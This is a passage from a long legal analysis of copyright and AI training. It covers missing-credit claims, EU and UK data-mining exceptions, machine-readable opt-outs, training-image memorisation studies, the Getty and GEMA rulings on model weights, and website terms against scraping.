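The owner must also show that someone removed the information intentionally, and knew or had reason to know that this would enable or hide an infringement. Google removed names to make captions easier for models to learn from, which is a plausible innocent reason. A company that wins on fair use is probably not liable under section 1202 either. Two days after his main ruling, Chhabria rejected the Kadrey plaintiffs' section 1202 claim because Meta's training was fair use, so there was no infringement to hide.

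Owners have also struggled with claims about what a model generates. Orrick dismissed the section 1202 claims in Andersen because the generated pictures were not identical to the artists' works. Stability makes a similar argument against EVOX, relying on *Doe v. GitHub*, a Ninth Circuit decision about computer code. It says that generating a new picture without EVOX's watermark is not the same as removing the watermark from an existing picture. Claims about the training copies avoid this problem, but harm is hard to show because nobody outside the company sees those copies. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed a case by two news websites against OpenAI because they had not shown any concrete harm from the removal of copyright information.

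A Los Angeles 3D artist brought this kind of claim against Meta in a proposed class action, alleging that the company had removed copyright information from art used to train AI. A California federal judge dismissed the case in 2026 but allowed the artist to correct the complaint and try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The dismissal therefore doesn't rule out such claims against companies that train on images.

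Someone who republishes a dataset's pictures may face more legal risk than a company that trains on them in private. Hugging Face hosts a copy of CC3M that includes the images themselves, with Google's rewritten captions. Each image is meant to be a copy of the original photograph, so the argument that a generated picture is a new work would not apply. To win a claim over a missing credit, a copyright owner would still have to prove that the publisher knew both that the credit was missing and that its absence would help someone infringe.

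## Whether European and British exceptions for data mining cover training

European Union law has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general one like American fair use, so a company that copies Reyl's heron photograph in Germany can't argue fair use. Two of the exceptions, both in *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), concern text and data mining. Article 3 is for scientific research, and Article 4 is for everyone. Each member state must write the directive's rules into national law, so the exact wording that a court applies varies by country.

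Britain left the EU without adopting this directive. British law has an older and narrower exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, added in 2014.

### The three exceptions side by side

| | Article 3 (EU) | Article 4 (EU) | Section 29A (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies | Anyone |
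| Purpose | Scientific research | Any | Non-commercial research only |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes | No |
| Can a contract override it? | No | Nothing in the directive prevents it | No |
| How long the user may keep copies | As long as the research needs them, including to check results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them | No fixed limit, but only for the same purpose |

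All three exceptions require lawful access to the work. Under the directive, this includes anything freely available online, so Reyl's public web page qualifies.

A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body that is non-profit, reinvests all its profits in research, or has a public-interest mission recognised by the state. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Ordinary partnerships with business are acceptable, so Stability AI's sponsorship of LAION-5B would not by itself disqualify LAION, particularly since anyone could download the index.

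The rules on contracts matter most for picture agencies. A university that subscribes to an agency's library can ignore a ban on data mining in the agency's terms, because Article 7 of the directive makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable. Article 7 does not mention Article 4, so a company with the same subscription may have to obey the ban. Researchers also have more freedom to keep their copies. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that others can check an empirical study only if its data remain available.

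Articles 3 and 4 allow people to make copies but not to share them. This suits LAION-5B, which only links to images, but creates difficulties for datasets that include them.

### Section 29A and British reform

Section 29A lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, as long as the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The exception depends on the purpose rather than the type of institution, so a company could rely on it for a study it only intends to publish, but a university could not use it to build a product. Copies must come with an acknowledgement of the source unless this is impractical, as it would be for ten million video clips.

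WebVid's compilers at Oxford appear to have relied on section 29A. Their terms referred to non-commercial research and private study, which is closer to the wording of section 29, an older rule on fair dealing, but section 29A fits what they did better. If it applied, Shutterstock's website terms could not have prevented them from copying the clips for their research. Transferring those copies, or using them for another purpose, would still have infringed the copyright unless the owner agreed, but the compilers avoided this problem by publishing only a list of addresses.

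In December 2024 the British government proposed a broader exception that would have allowed commercial data mining unless owners opted out, as Article 4 does. Musicians, writers and artists campaigned against it. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required ministers to report on copyright and AI but left section 29A unchanged. By the time ministers reported, in March 2026, the government no longer preferred the opt-out proposal. A company training a commercial image generator in Britain therefore still has no data mining exception to rely on, and needs the owners' permission for the copies it makes there.

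### Kneschke v. LAION

The most important European case on image datasets concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke had licensed to a stock agency. LAION's software downloaded it from the agency's website in the second half of 2021, and LAION then used a trained model to check whether the picture matched its description. Since at least January 2021, the agency's terms had stated in English that visitors may not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site, including for downloading or scraping.

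Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to prohibit this use of his picture. On September 27, 2024, the court ruled for LAION under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which puts Article 3 into German law. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the court held that creating a dataset can be scientific research even if the compiler has no research question. It was enough that LAION offered the dataset to researchers free of charge.

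The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025. It agreed that the research exception applied, because the dataset was meant to produce knowledge in the future. It also found that LAION counted as a research body, because its statutes make it non-profit and it gives its results away.

The appeal court went further than the Regional Court by also accepting the general exception, which is section 44b in German law and Article 4 in the directive. Data mining means automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns and correlations. The court considered LAION's caption check a straightforward example of this.

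German law lets owners opt out of the general exception, so the agency's ban could have defeated LAION's defence under it. But an opt-out for online material must be machine-readable, and the court held that Kneschke had not shown that the ban was machine-readable in 2021. Even if the opt-out had been valid, LAION would have won under the research exception, which the ban did not affect but which a company could not have used.

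Both rulings concern the building of a dataset. LAION copied the photograph to check a caption, not to train an image generator, and the appeal court expressly declined to decide whether training a generative model is data mining. A company that trains on LAION-5B can cite the case to support its general reading of the exception, but it needs to justify a different kind of copying.

The appeal court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice. The decision expected on December 17, 2026 may not settle every question, because a national court of last resort must normally refer unclear questions of European law to the EU's Court of Justice. The meaning of "machine-readable" is an obvious candidate for referral.

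### What counts as a machine-readable opt-out

Article 4 applies only if the owner has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. The directive's introduction gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of such means. This supports owners who rely on written terms, but it doesn't settle whether any written terms are enough or only those that software can process.

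Courts have answered this question differently, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) shows. The Dutch and Danish cases did not concern AI training.

| Court and date | What an opt-out requires | Is a ban in ordinary language enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Software can interpret it | Probably yes, though the court did not have to decide |
| Amsterdam District Court, late 2024 | Automated systems can detect and process it in practice | Only if they can do so |
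| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | It appears in a publicly accessible policy on the website | Yes |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg, December 2025 | Software can interpret it and then automatically leave the work out | No, for copying in 2021 |

The Danish court came close to treating everything on a public web page as machine-readable, since a computer can load the page. The Hamburg appeal court set a stricter test, under which software must be able to find the ban, work out that it covers data mining and skip the picture without human help. The agency's terms did not mention data mining, so a program would have had to infer a ban on mining from a general ban on bots. LAION had argued that an opt-out works only if software can locate and classify it without any risk of misunderstanding.

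The appeal court's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because nobody can read the terms of millions of websites by hand. LAION's standard is probably too strict, since even lawyers sometimes misunderstand terms of service. The Danish reading is simpler for owners, but it makes the words "machine-readable" almost meaningless for anything online.

The appeal court judged the ban by the technology available in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. Few people then had software that could reliably interpret a page of legal terms. Language models now do this routinely, and Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying in 2025. A company that downloads the same photograph today could therefore lose a case like the one LAION won. Its lawyers might reply that running a language model on every website's terms is too expensive, but that argument weakens as prices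 fall.

A company that starts from the LAION-5B or CommonPool index does not know which site's terms to read, because whoever compiled the index discarded that information. Article 4 does not excuse the company on that ground. If Reyl's opt-out on her own page is valid, the company probably can't rely on the exception, even if it never saw the page.

### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice also raises the question that the Hamburg court avoided. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini's language models on its articles and had reproduced those articles in answers to users. In April 2025 a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

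Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they decide but cannot bind them, published his opinion on November 3, 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers the two training questions inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because the press publishers' right the company relied on covers only online use. He still said that, in his view, Article 4 generally allows training on protected works.

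Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, starts from the position that training involves copying, then considers whether the data mining exception in Article 4 covers the copies. The case is about text, but Article 4 applies to works of every kind, so the same reasoning would apply to photographs.

The definition of data mining supports Szpunar's conclusion, because an image generator learns correlations between words and the shapes and colours that go with them. The main objection is that legislators had something else in mind when they wrote the directive. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of scholars, points out that the directive predates public tools such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. However, a law can cover technology that legislators didn't foresee, and the EU has since written the AI Act on the assumption that Article 4 applies to general-purpose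 models.

Critics also rely on the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that the mining exceptions have to meet this test. An agency could cite Shutterstock's contracts with AI companies to argue that selling pictures for training is now part of their normal exploitation. Szpunar concludes that the test does not call for a narrower reading of the exceptions. The opt-out supports his view, because an agency that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights and then charge for them, but it is less help to an owner who didn't know about it when a company copied her work.

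*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar attaches two limits to the data mining exception. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt as an opt-out. A reservation in a website's terms may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's test and suggests a different result today than in 2021.

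Szpunar calls some of his views on these hypothetical questions provisional. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, their judgment could leave the scope of Article 4 undecided. In that case, a reference from the German court in Kneschke's case might be the quickest way to get an answer, at least about datasets.

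### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, but it does not create another copyright exception. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these models include large image and video generators. The companies must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Both duties apply even if a company gives its model away under an open-source licence.

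The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), companies must list all large public datasets they used, describe their private ones and name their crawlers. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, while smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

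Reyl's small website would almost certainly not be on that list. The dataset names are more useful to her. If a summary mentions LAION-5B, she can look for her heron picture in a copy of the index. But an entry there would not prove that the company copied the picture, because the company may have trained on a filtered part of the dataset or found a dead link.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties and has had enforcement powers since August 2026, but an owner who wants compensation still has to sue for infringement. It is unclear how far the duties reach abroad. A recital of the Act (part of its explanatory introduction) extends the duty to have a copyright policy to companies that train outside the EU, so that they gain no advantage by moving. But copyright is territorial, and Szpunar treats it as a separate question whether EU law can protect works against training elsewhere.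 A company that trained in California might therefore have to explain to the AI Office how it treats European opt-outs and still rely on American fair use in court.

### Which opt-outs companies have agreed to follow

Most large American and European model developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt and to respecting other machine-readable opt-out protocols that come from standards bodies or an EU-level agreement (Open Future, 2026).

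The Commission has not yet secured that agreement. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission asked for views on possible protocols and plans to publish a list, which it will review at least every two years. Participants in a first workshop in June 2026 disagreed, and the Commission postponed the second. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a blog with a technology-industry viewpoint, reports that the Commission was examining seven solutions. The post calls all seven unsuitable and complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops.

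For photographs, the choice of opt-out protocol matters a great deal because robots.txt applies to a website, and only the site's operator can change it. Reyl can do this on her own site, but a photographer on Flickr can't. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, helped to create a data mining field in its photo metadata so that the opt-out can be stored in the image file. A company that downloads the picture from an index would then receive the opt-out even without knowing the original page. *Copyright & AI* objects that websites routinely strip metadata and that anyone can alter it. Both points are true, so several kinds of opt-out should be accepted, including any metadata that survives.

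The Commission has also studied a central registry, in which an owner would record an opt-out and software would recognise the work by its content. Pinsent Masons reports that the study found this could work even after people share, reformat or rename a file. A registry could solve the problem of the missing web page, since a company could check each picture in CC3M or CommonPool before training. It would still need a way to verify that whoever registers a photograph owns it.

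On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a shared robots.txt signal that a site can use to tell all participating crawlers not to use it for training. At present a site has to name each crawler separately. The companies have promised to support the signal by 2027. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal is not an official standard but may become one in practice because of who supports it.

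An opt-out signal in robots.txt helps only if whoever downloads the images reads that file, and CommonPool's download tool does not. A company that has signed the Code and uses such a tool could break its commitment even without running its own crawler. It might argue that a tool that downloads images from a list is not a crawler. This distinction does not matter under Article 4, because an owner's valid opt-out applies to any copying for data mining.

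### Commercial training on a research dataset

Suppose a German university downloads Reyl's photograph for a research dataset after she has opted out. Article 3 allows this, because owners can't opt out of scientific research. The university then publishes an index that includes her picture, and a company wants to use it to train a commercial image generator.

The company needs Article 4 for the copies it makes itself, so Reyl's opt-out applies to those copies. A lawfully compiled index may therefore contain many pictures that a company isn't allowed to use. The problem gets worse as the index ages, because the company must also respect opt-outs that owners added after the compiler visited. LAION's victory in Hamburg doesn't help the company with any of these pictures.

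If the university hands over the pictures themselves, its own legal position also becomes doubtful, because Article 3 covers copying but not supplying copies to the public. German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a defined group for joint research, or with people who check the results. A company building a product belongs to neither group, and if it has no lawful source for the pictures, it may lack the lawful access that Article 4 requires. LAION's BVD-RAW is open only to approved researchers, but even this may go beyond what German law allows, because laboratories that apply separately are not obviously doing joint research. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks the Commission to clarify that Article 3 lets researchers publish their datasets so that others can reproduce their work.

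It is unclear how the exceptions apply if the university trains the generator itself and publishes the weights. The company then copies no photographs unless the weights contain them, and courts in Munich and London have reached different results on that question. The directive's ban on preferential access applies to a company that controls a research body and gets its results early, but not to one that waits for the public release, even if it paid for some of the computing power.

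One can defend this outcome. Article 3 requires a research purpose at the time of copying, and the directive encourages universities to work with industry. Research would be of little use if nobody could apply it commercially. But the directive also says that owners receive no compensation under Article 3 because the exception is limited to scientific research bodies, so any harm should be minimal. That reasoning is hard to accept if a free research model becomes the basis of a paid service that competes with the photographers whose pictures were used to train the model.

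Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Copyright Society Opinion on Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) says that the commercial use of models trained for research needs particular attention. It also warns that opt-outs under Article 4 could reduce the material available to researchers. For example, a photographer who doesn't trust companies to respect her opt-out may put her pictures behind a login, and then researchers lose access too.

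The Commission is preparing a review of the directive. Its consultation, which covered the relationship between copyright and research, ran from September 29 to November 3, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Creative Commons wants a broad research exception with no commercial restriction, so that universities can work with companies more easily. The European Copyright Society has asked the Commission to consider ways of paying creators, such as a right to remuneration. Such a right could let companies build on research models while giving photographers some of the proceeds, but it would still require a way to identify which photographers to pay.

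## Whether a trained model contains copies of its training data

When a company finishes training, it can delete the photographs and keep only the model weights. If the weights contain no copy of Reyl's heron photograph, her licence conditions apply only to the copies made to train the model, and the company can publish the weights or sell pictures made with them without crediting her. If the weights do contain her photograph, publishing them also needs her permission. Everyone who downloads them makes another copy of the photograph, so her conditions could also bind people who have never seen the training set.

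A court could reach a similar result by treating the weights as an adaptation of every training picture, including those that nobody can extract from the model. The developers of GPT-NL chose their data with that possibility in mind. The London and Munich courts that have ruled on model weights considered the narrower question of whether the weights contain a copy or count as one.

### How researchers get training pictures back out

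Researchers cannot find copied images by inspecting a model's weights, so they generate many pictures, pick out the ones that look like near-duplicates, and check them against the training data.

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. Images generated from the same caption normally differ, so a cluster of nearly identical ones suggests that the model is reproducing a particular picture. The team confirmed 94 copies with an automatic measure and raised the total to 109 by inspecting images by eye. That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though the team had chosen captions for which copying was most likely.

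The rate was much higher for small models trained on CIFAR-10, where the team recovered 1,280 of the 50,000 tiny training images, or 2.6%. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, credits the team with extracting over a thousand examples from text-to-image models, but most of them came from the CIFAR-10 models. The two rates are not directly comparable. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the CIFAR-10 attack relied on a searchable training set and on several models trained on different parts of the data.

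Duplication is the best-established cause of memorisation. In large models such as Stable Diffusion, extraction succeeds more often for pictures that occur more often in the training data, and removing duplicates makes it less successful. A small dataset has a similar effect, because training repeats each picture many times. So does fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small specialised collection, such as one illustrator's drawings.

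Captions also affect copying. Research from 2023, summarised in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found that text prompts contribute about as much to copying as duplicates do, and that models without prompts copy much less. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) also links copying to the text, which CLIP turns into numbers before the image generator uses it. A rare name or phrase can act as a label for one picture. If so, Reyl's original alt-text, which mentions a narrowboat and Leeds, is more likely to make a model reproduce her photograph than the simplified caption in CC3M is.

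Researchers disagree about which pictures are most at risk of being memorized. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London quoted a technical primer, accepted by both sides, that lists duplication as the presumed main cause, along with "outliers" that do not fit the patterns in other pictures. But *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) says in its title that models favour typical pictures. If typical pictures are more at risk, copying will be harder to prove, since a generated heron may resemble Reyl's photograph only because many heron photographs look alike.

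Published counts of memorised training examples are minimums. Most extraction methods depend on aids such as the original captions or access to the training set, so a failed attempt does not show that a model has memorised nothing. Researchers have also extracted training images from models without text prompts, which had seemed safer, by training a classifier on the model's own output and using it in place of a prompt.

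Researchers have studied memorisation much less in video generators than in image generators. Shutterstock's watermark is an obvious candidate for memorisation by models trained on WebVid, because it appeared on so many of the clips. A model that reproduces the watermark can't necessarily reproduce a clip, though the many similar frames within a clip may act like duplicates and make memorisation more likely.

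### Why a small file can still hold exact copies

Stability AI's supporters often argue that its models are too small to contain copies of their training data. An expert in the London case calculated that LAION-5B is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, whereas the weights of an early Stable Diffusion model take up 3.44 gigabytes. If the model was trained on two billion pictures, its weights amount to less than two bytes per picture, and a single colour pixel normally takes three.

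The calculation shows that the model can't have kept all its training pictures, but it could have kept some. At 50 kilobytes each, about the size of a small JPEG, the 109 pictures from the 2023 study would take up 5.5 megabytes, or less than 0.2% of the file. The primer explains that a network may use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual pictures.

An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk that a model has memorised any particular photograph. Reyl's heron photograph, which appears on one website, is probably safe. A publicity portrait or product photograph that hundreds of sites have reposted is at much greater risk.

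### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI in London as well as in the United States. By the end of the trial in June 2025, it had dropped two of its main claims, one because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and the other because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. The remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. British law restricts importing or distributing an "article" that the importer or distributor knows or has reason to believe is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

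Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability could not have made them without copying Getty's photographs. It did not argue that the weights contained the photographs.

Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on November 4, 2025. She held that an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point, however briefly. In an earlier British case, a memory chip that held parts of a video game for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy only during that time. Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored any of Getty's works, so they were not an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied the photographs to produce the weights.

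Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object, so people who downloaded the weights in Britain had imported them, possibly millions of times. Using Stability's own website did not count as importing, because the model stayed on servers abroad. If a court finds that a model's weights are an infringing copy, a developer that lets the British public download them will face a claim that it would avoid by offering the model only as a service hosted abroad.

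In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she calls the meaning of "infringing copy" a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on November 10, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The appeal can't settle whether training in Britain would have been lawful, because Getty abandoned its claim about training. Smith had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on it.

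### GEMA v. OpenAI and GEMA v. Suno

The Munich Regional Court has twice found that model weights contained copies of training data, both times in cases brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. The cases concern songs, but the German reproduction right that GEMA relied on also protects photographs.

The first ruling, in November 2025, was about the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained lyrics that users could retrieve, according to Particle.news' *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics*. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and for the memorised lyrics, the probability of the correct token was often close to 100%, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports. When the probabilities are that high throughout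 a verse, the model will write it out nearly every time.

The court held that fixing a work in probability values is a reproduction if people can later perceive the work by technical means, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. OpenAI has appealed.

The July 31, 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno is closer to the image cases, because part of Suno's system is a diffusion model and the disputed output was similar to the originals rather than identical. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the title, style and original lyrics of six well-known works, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each prompt until they got a close match, which took 4 attempts for one song and 176 for another.

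The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for an expert. They concluded that the melodies must have come from the model, since the prompts did not contain them. The output did not have to be identical to the originals, just as MP3 and JPEG files discard detail but leave the song or picture recognisable. Simmons & Simmons call the court's test "indirect perceptibility", under which it is enough that people can perceive the work with the help of the generator.

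Choosing the best of 176 attempts weakens the evidence. With enough attempts, a generator might produce a short bass figure by chance, but it is unlikely to produce the recognisable tune of a famous song. The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts can't get a song when she wants it. But it held that, under a broader German right, offering the model to the public still communicated the memorised songs to the public.

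Some copyright experts reject the court's account of memorisation. According to Pinsent Masons, they argue that a model stores information in scattered fragments and combines them only when a user enters a prompt. This description is reasonably accurate, but it does not distinguish a model from a JPEG. A better objection is that a JPEG gives the same picture every time, while a model's output can vary. The court answered that Suno's model also gives the same result for the same internal state and input, and that the randomness comes from a later selection step.

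The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. It applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. The judges distinguished Bartz and Kadrey because the output in those cases had contained no similar copies. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* links the finding of infringement to output that reproduces the works after relatively simple prompts. The court wrote, "Not all models memorize their training data." Suno could still appeal when lawyers analysed the judgment in August.

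### How much of the conflict is about law

| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a copy | Something that contains the work, even briefly | Probability values from which people can perceive the work by technical means | Stored values from which the generator can produce a recognisable version |
| Evidence that the model memorised the claimant's works | None, and Getty did not allege it | Retrievable lyrics | Recognisable versions of six works |
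| Are the weights a copy? | No | Yes, of the memorised lyrics | Yes, of the memorised works |

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, overstates the conflict between the Suno and London rulings when it says that they directly contradict each other. The experts in London agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to its training images, but Smith had no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's images. A Munich judge with the same evidence would have had no memorised work to rule on, and might well have dismissed the claim too.

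The difference is therefore mostly about evidence, but partly about law. British law defines copying as reproduction "in any material form", including electronic storage in any medium. A copyright owner who extracted her photograph from a model could argue that the model stores a copy under this definition. The developer would quote Smith's description of the weights as purely the product of learned patterns, and would say that being able to regenerate a picture is not the same as storing it. The Munich court has rejected that distinction, but no British court has yet had to decide whether it holds for a memorised work.

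The U.S. Copyright Office's position on memorised works is close to the Munich court's. Getty's argument on appeal is broader than both. If it succeeds, a model could be an infringing copy of a photograph it has not memorised, simply because the developer copied that photograph in training.

### Weights trained on COCO and released to the public

Suppose a company trains an image generator on COCO's roughly 120,000 captioned pictures, ignores the licence field, and posts the weights for anyone to download. Suppose also that it trained the model to attract customers to a paid version, and that no copyright exception covers what it did. The company has already broken the terms of the non-commercial pictures by copying them, but not the terms of the pictures under the plain share-alike licence, which allows commercial copying in private. The legal effect of releasing the weights depends on whether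 they contain copies of the pictures.

| Condition | If the weights contain no copy | If the weights contain a memorised photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | It does not restrict the release or later uses of the weights | The company's release is outside the licence, and so is copying the weights for a business |
| Attribution | The company owes no credit for the release | Anyone who shares the weights must credit the photographer |
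| Share-alike | The company may choose any licence for the model | The photograph keeps its licence, and the whole model needs the same one only if it is an adaptation |
| No derivatives | It does not restrict the release | Nobody may share the weights if the memorised version counts as an adaptation |

On the first answer, a start-up can download the weights and sell pictures made with them, even though the company's training was unlawful. It would still need to check those pictures, because one that copies a photograph can infringe copyright regardless of what the weights contain. Advocate General Szpunar has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini's responses if they copy news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

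If the Munich court is right, the licence conditions apply only to the memorised photographs, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. The weights would contain about 37 of COCO's pictures at the rate from the 2023 study of Stable Diffusion, and about 3,100 at the CIFAR-10 rate. If COCO's licences have the same proportions as the Flickr pictures that CommonCanvas's developers counted, about 25 of the 37, or 2,100 of the 3,100, would be under non-commercial licences. These figures are not predictions, but COCO is small by current standards, so the company would probably have to show each picture to the model many times, which makes memorisation more likely.

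Releasing the model could infringe copyright if it has memorised even one photograph licensed only for non-commercial use. The share-alike condition has a narrower effect, because the Munich court found copies of particular songs inside Suno's model but did not hold that the whole model was an adaptation of them. A photographer who used a share-alike licence could insist on credit and on her licence terms for her own picture, but that ruling alone would not entitle her to demand that the company release the whole model under her licence.

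If Getty wins its appeal, the non-commercial condition will matter most in Britain, and memorisation will not matter. The weights could be an infringing copy of every non-commercial picture, because this company would have infringed if it had copied those pictures in Britain. They would not be an infringing copy of the plain share-alike pictures, which the company was allowed to copy. COCO's licence field would also make it hard for the company to claim it had no reason to know that the weights were an infringing copy.

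A memorised photograph is hard to remove from a model. Stability could block prompts on its own service, but not when people run the weights on their own computers. One group of researchers had claimed to locate the neurons responsible for memorised pictures, but *Finding DoRI* (2025) concluded that memorisation is not local, which suggests there may be no single part of the file to delete. The company could retrain the model without the photograph and post new weights, but everyone who had already downloaded the old ones would still have them.

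## Whether website terms and download barriers bind those who train

When a dataset is an index, its users must download the pictures or videos themselves before training a model. COCO's entries link to Flickr, WebVid's to Shutterstock, and those of HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M to YouTube. These sites set terms for their visitors, and YouTube also uses technical measures that make its videos hard to download. A company with a good copyright defence for training may still face a claim over how it obtained the files.

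### What the sites forbid

YouTube's terms forbid visitors to use automated means such as "robots, botnets or scrapers", except for public search engines that obey its robots.txt file and anyone with its written permission. They also forbid downloading a video unless the service offers a download or permission comes from YouTube and, where necessary, the video's owner. These rules apply whatever the downloader plans to do, so they cover training without having to mention it. *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI* reports that the creators who sued Snap state in their complaint that the terms "expressly prohibit scraping, unauthorized downloading, bulk extraction" and other data mining.

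Since December 2024, YouTube creators have had a setting that lets outside companies train on their videos. It is off by default, unlike Shutterstock's arrangement, which includes contributors until they object. The companies that creators could originally choose included Amazon, Apple, ByteDance and Runway.

Flickr has long offered an official API, free for non-commercial use and available for commercial use by prior arrangement. But a program doesn't need the API to download images from the Flickr URLs in COCO's annotation file, because those URLs point directly to the image server. The COCO consortium tells users to follow Flickr's terms, though some users may never have made a contract with Flickr.

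### Who has agreed to the terms

American courts usually enforce terms that a visitor accepted by clicking a button. They are more sceptical when a site only links to its terms and treats every visit as consent. In 2014 an appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms linked at the bottom of the bookseller's pages, because nothing showed that he had noticed them. Software that collects image files never displays the page or the link.

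However, the people who run the software may know the terms. Verio, an internet company, sent automated queries to Register.com's database, and each answer came with conditions on its use. An appeals court held in 2004 that Verio had accepted those conditions because it kept sending queries every day while fully aware of them. A company that scrapes YouTube after its lawyers have read the site's terms is in a similar position.

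Whether a website's terms restrict scraping also depends on their wording. In January 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. YouTube wrote its terms more broadly, to cover visitors without an account too.

The same rules apply to a dataset's repository. A file of conditions posted beside a public download is weak evidence that a downloader agreed to them, while the application form for LAION's BVD-RAW is strong evidence. Even when a user has agreed, normally only the dataset's publisher could sue for breach of the agreement, not the people whose videos it indexes.

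A publisher that sued might not recover much, because it gave the index away and so lost no sales. It could instead ask a court to order the company to stop using the index, or rely on copyright in any captions it owns. A website can claim the cost of the extra traffic, and perhaps a lost fee if it sells access. Some sites set the sum in advance. In 2024, X (formerly Twitter) added to its terms a charge of $15,000 per million posts for people who access more than a million in a day. Courts enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss.

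### When copyright law displaces a contract

In the United States, contract law is state law, and federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers.

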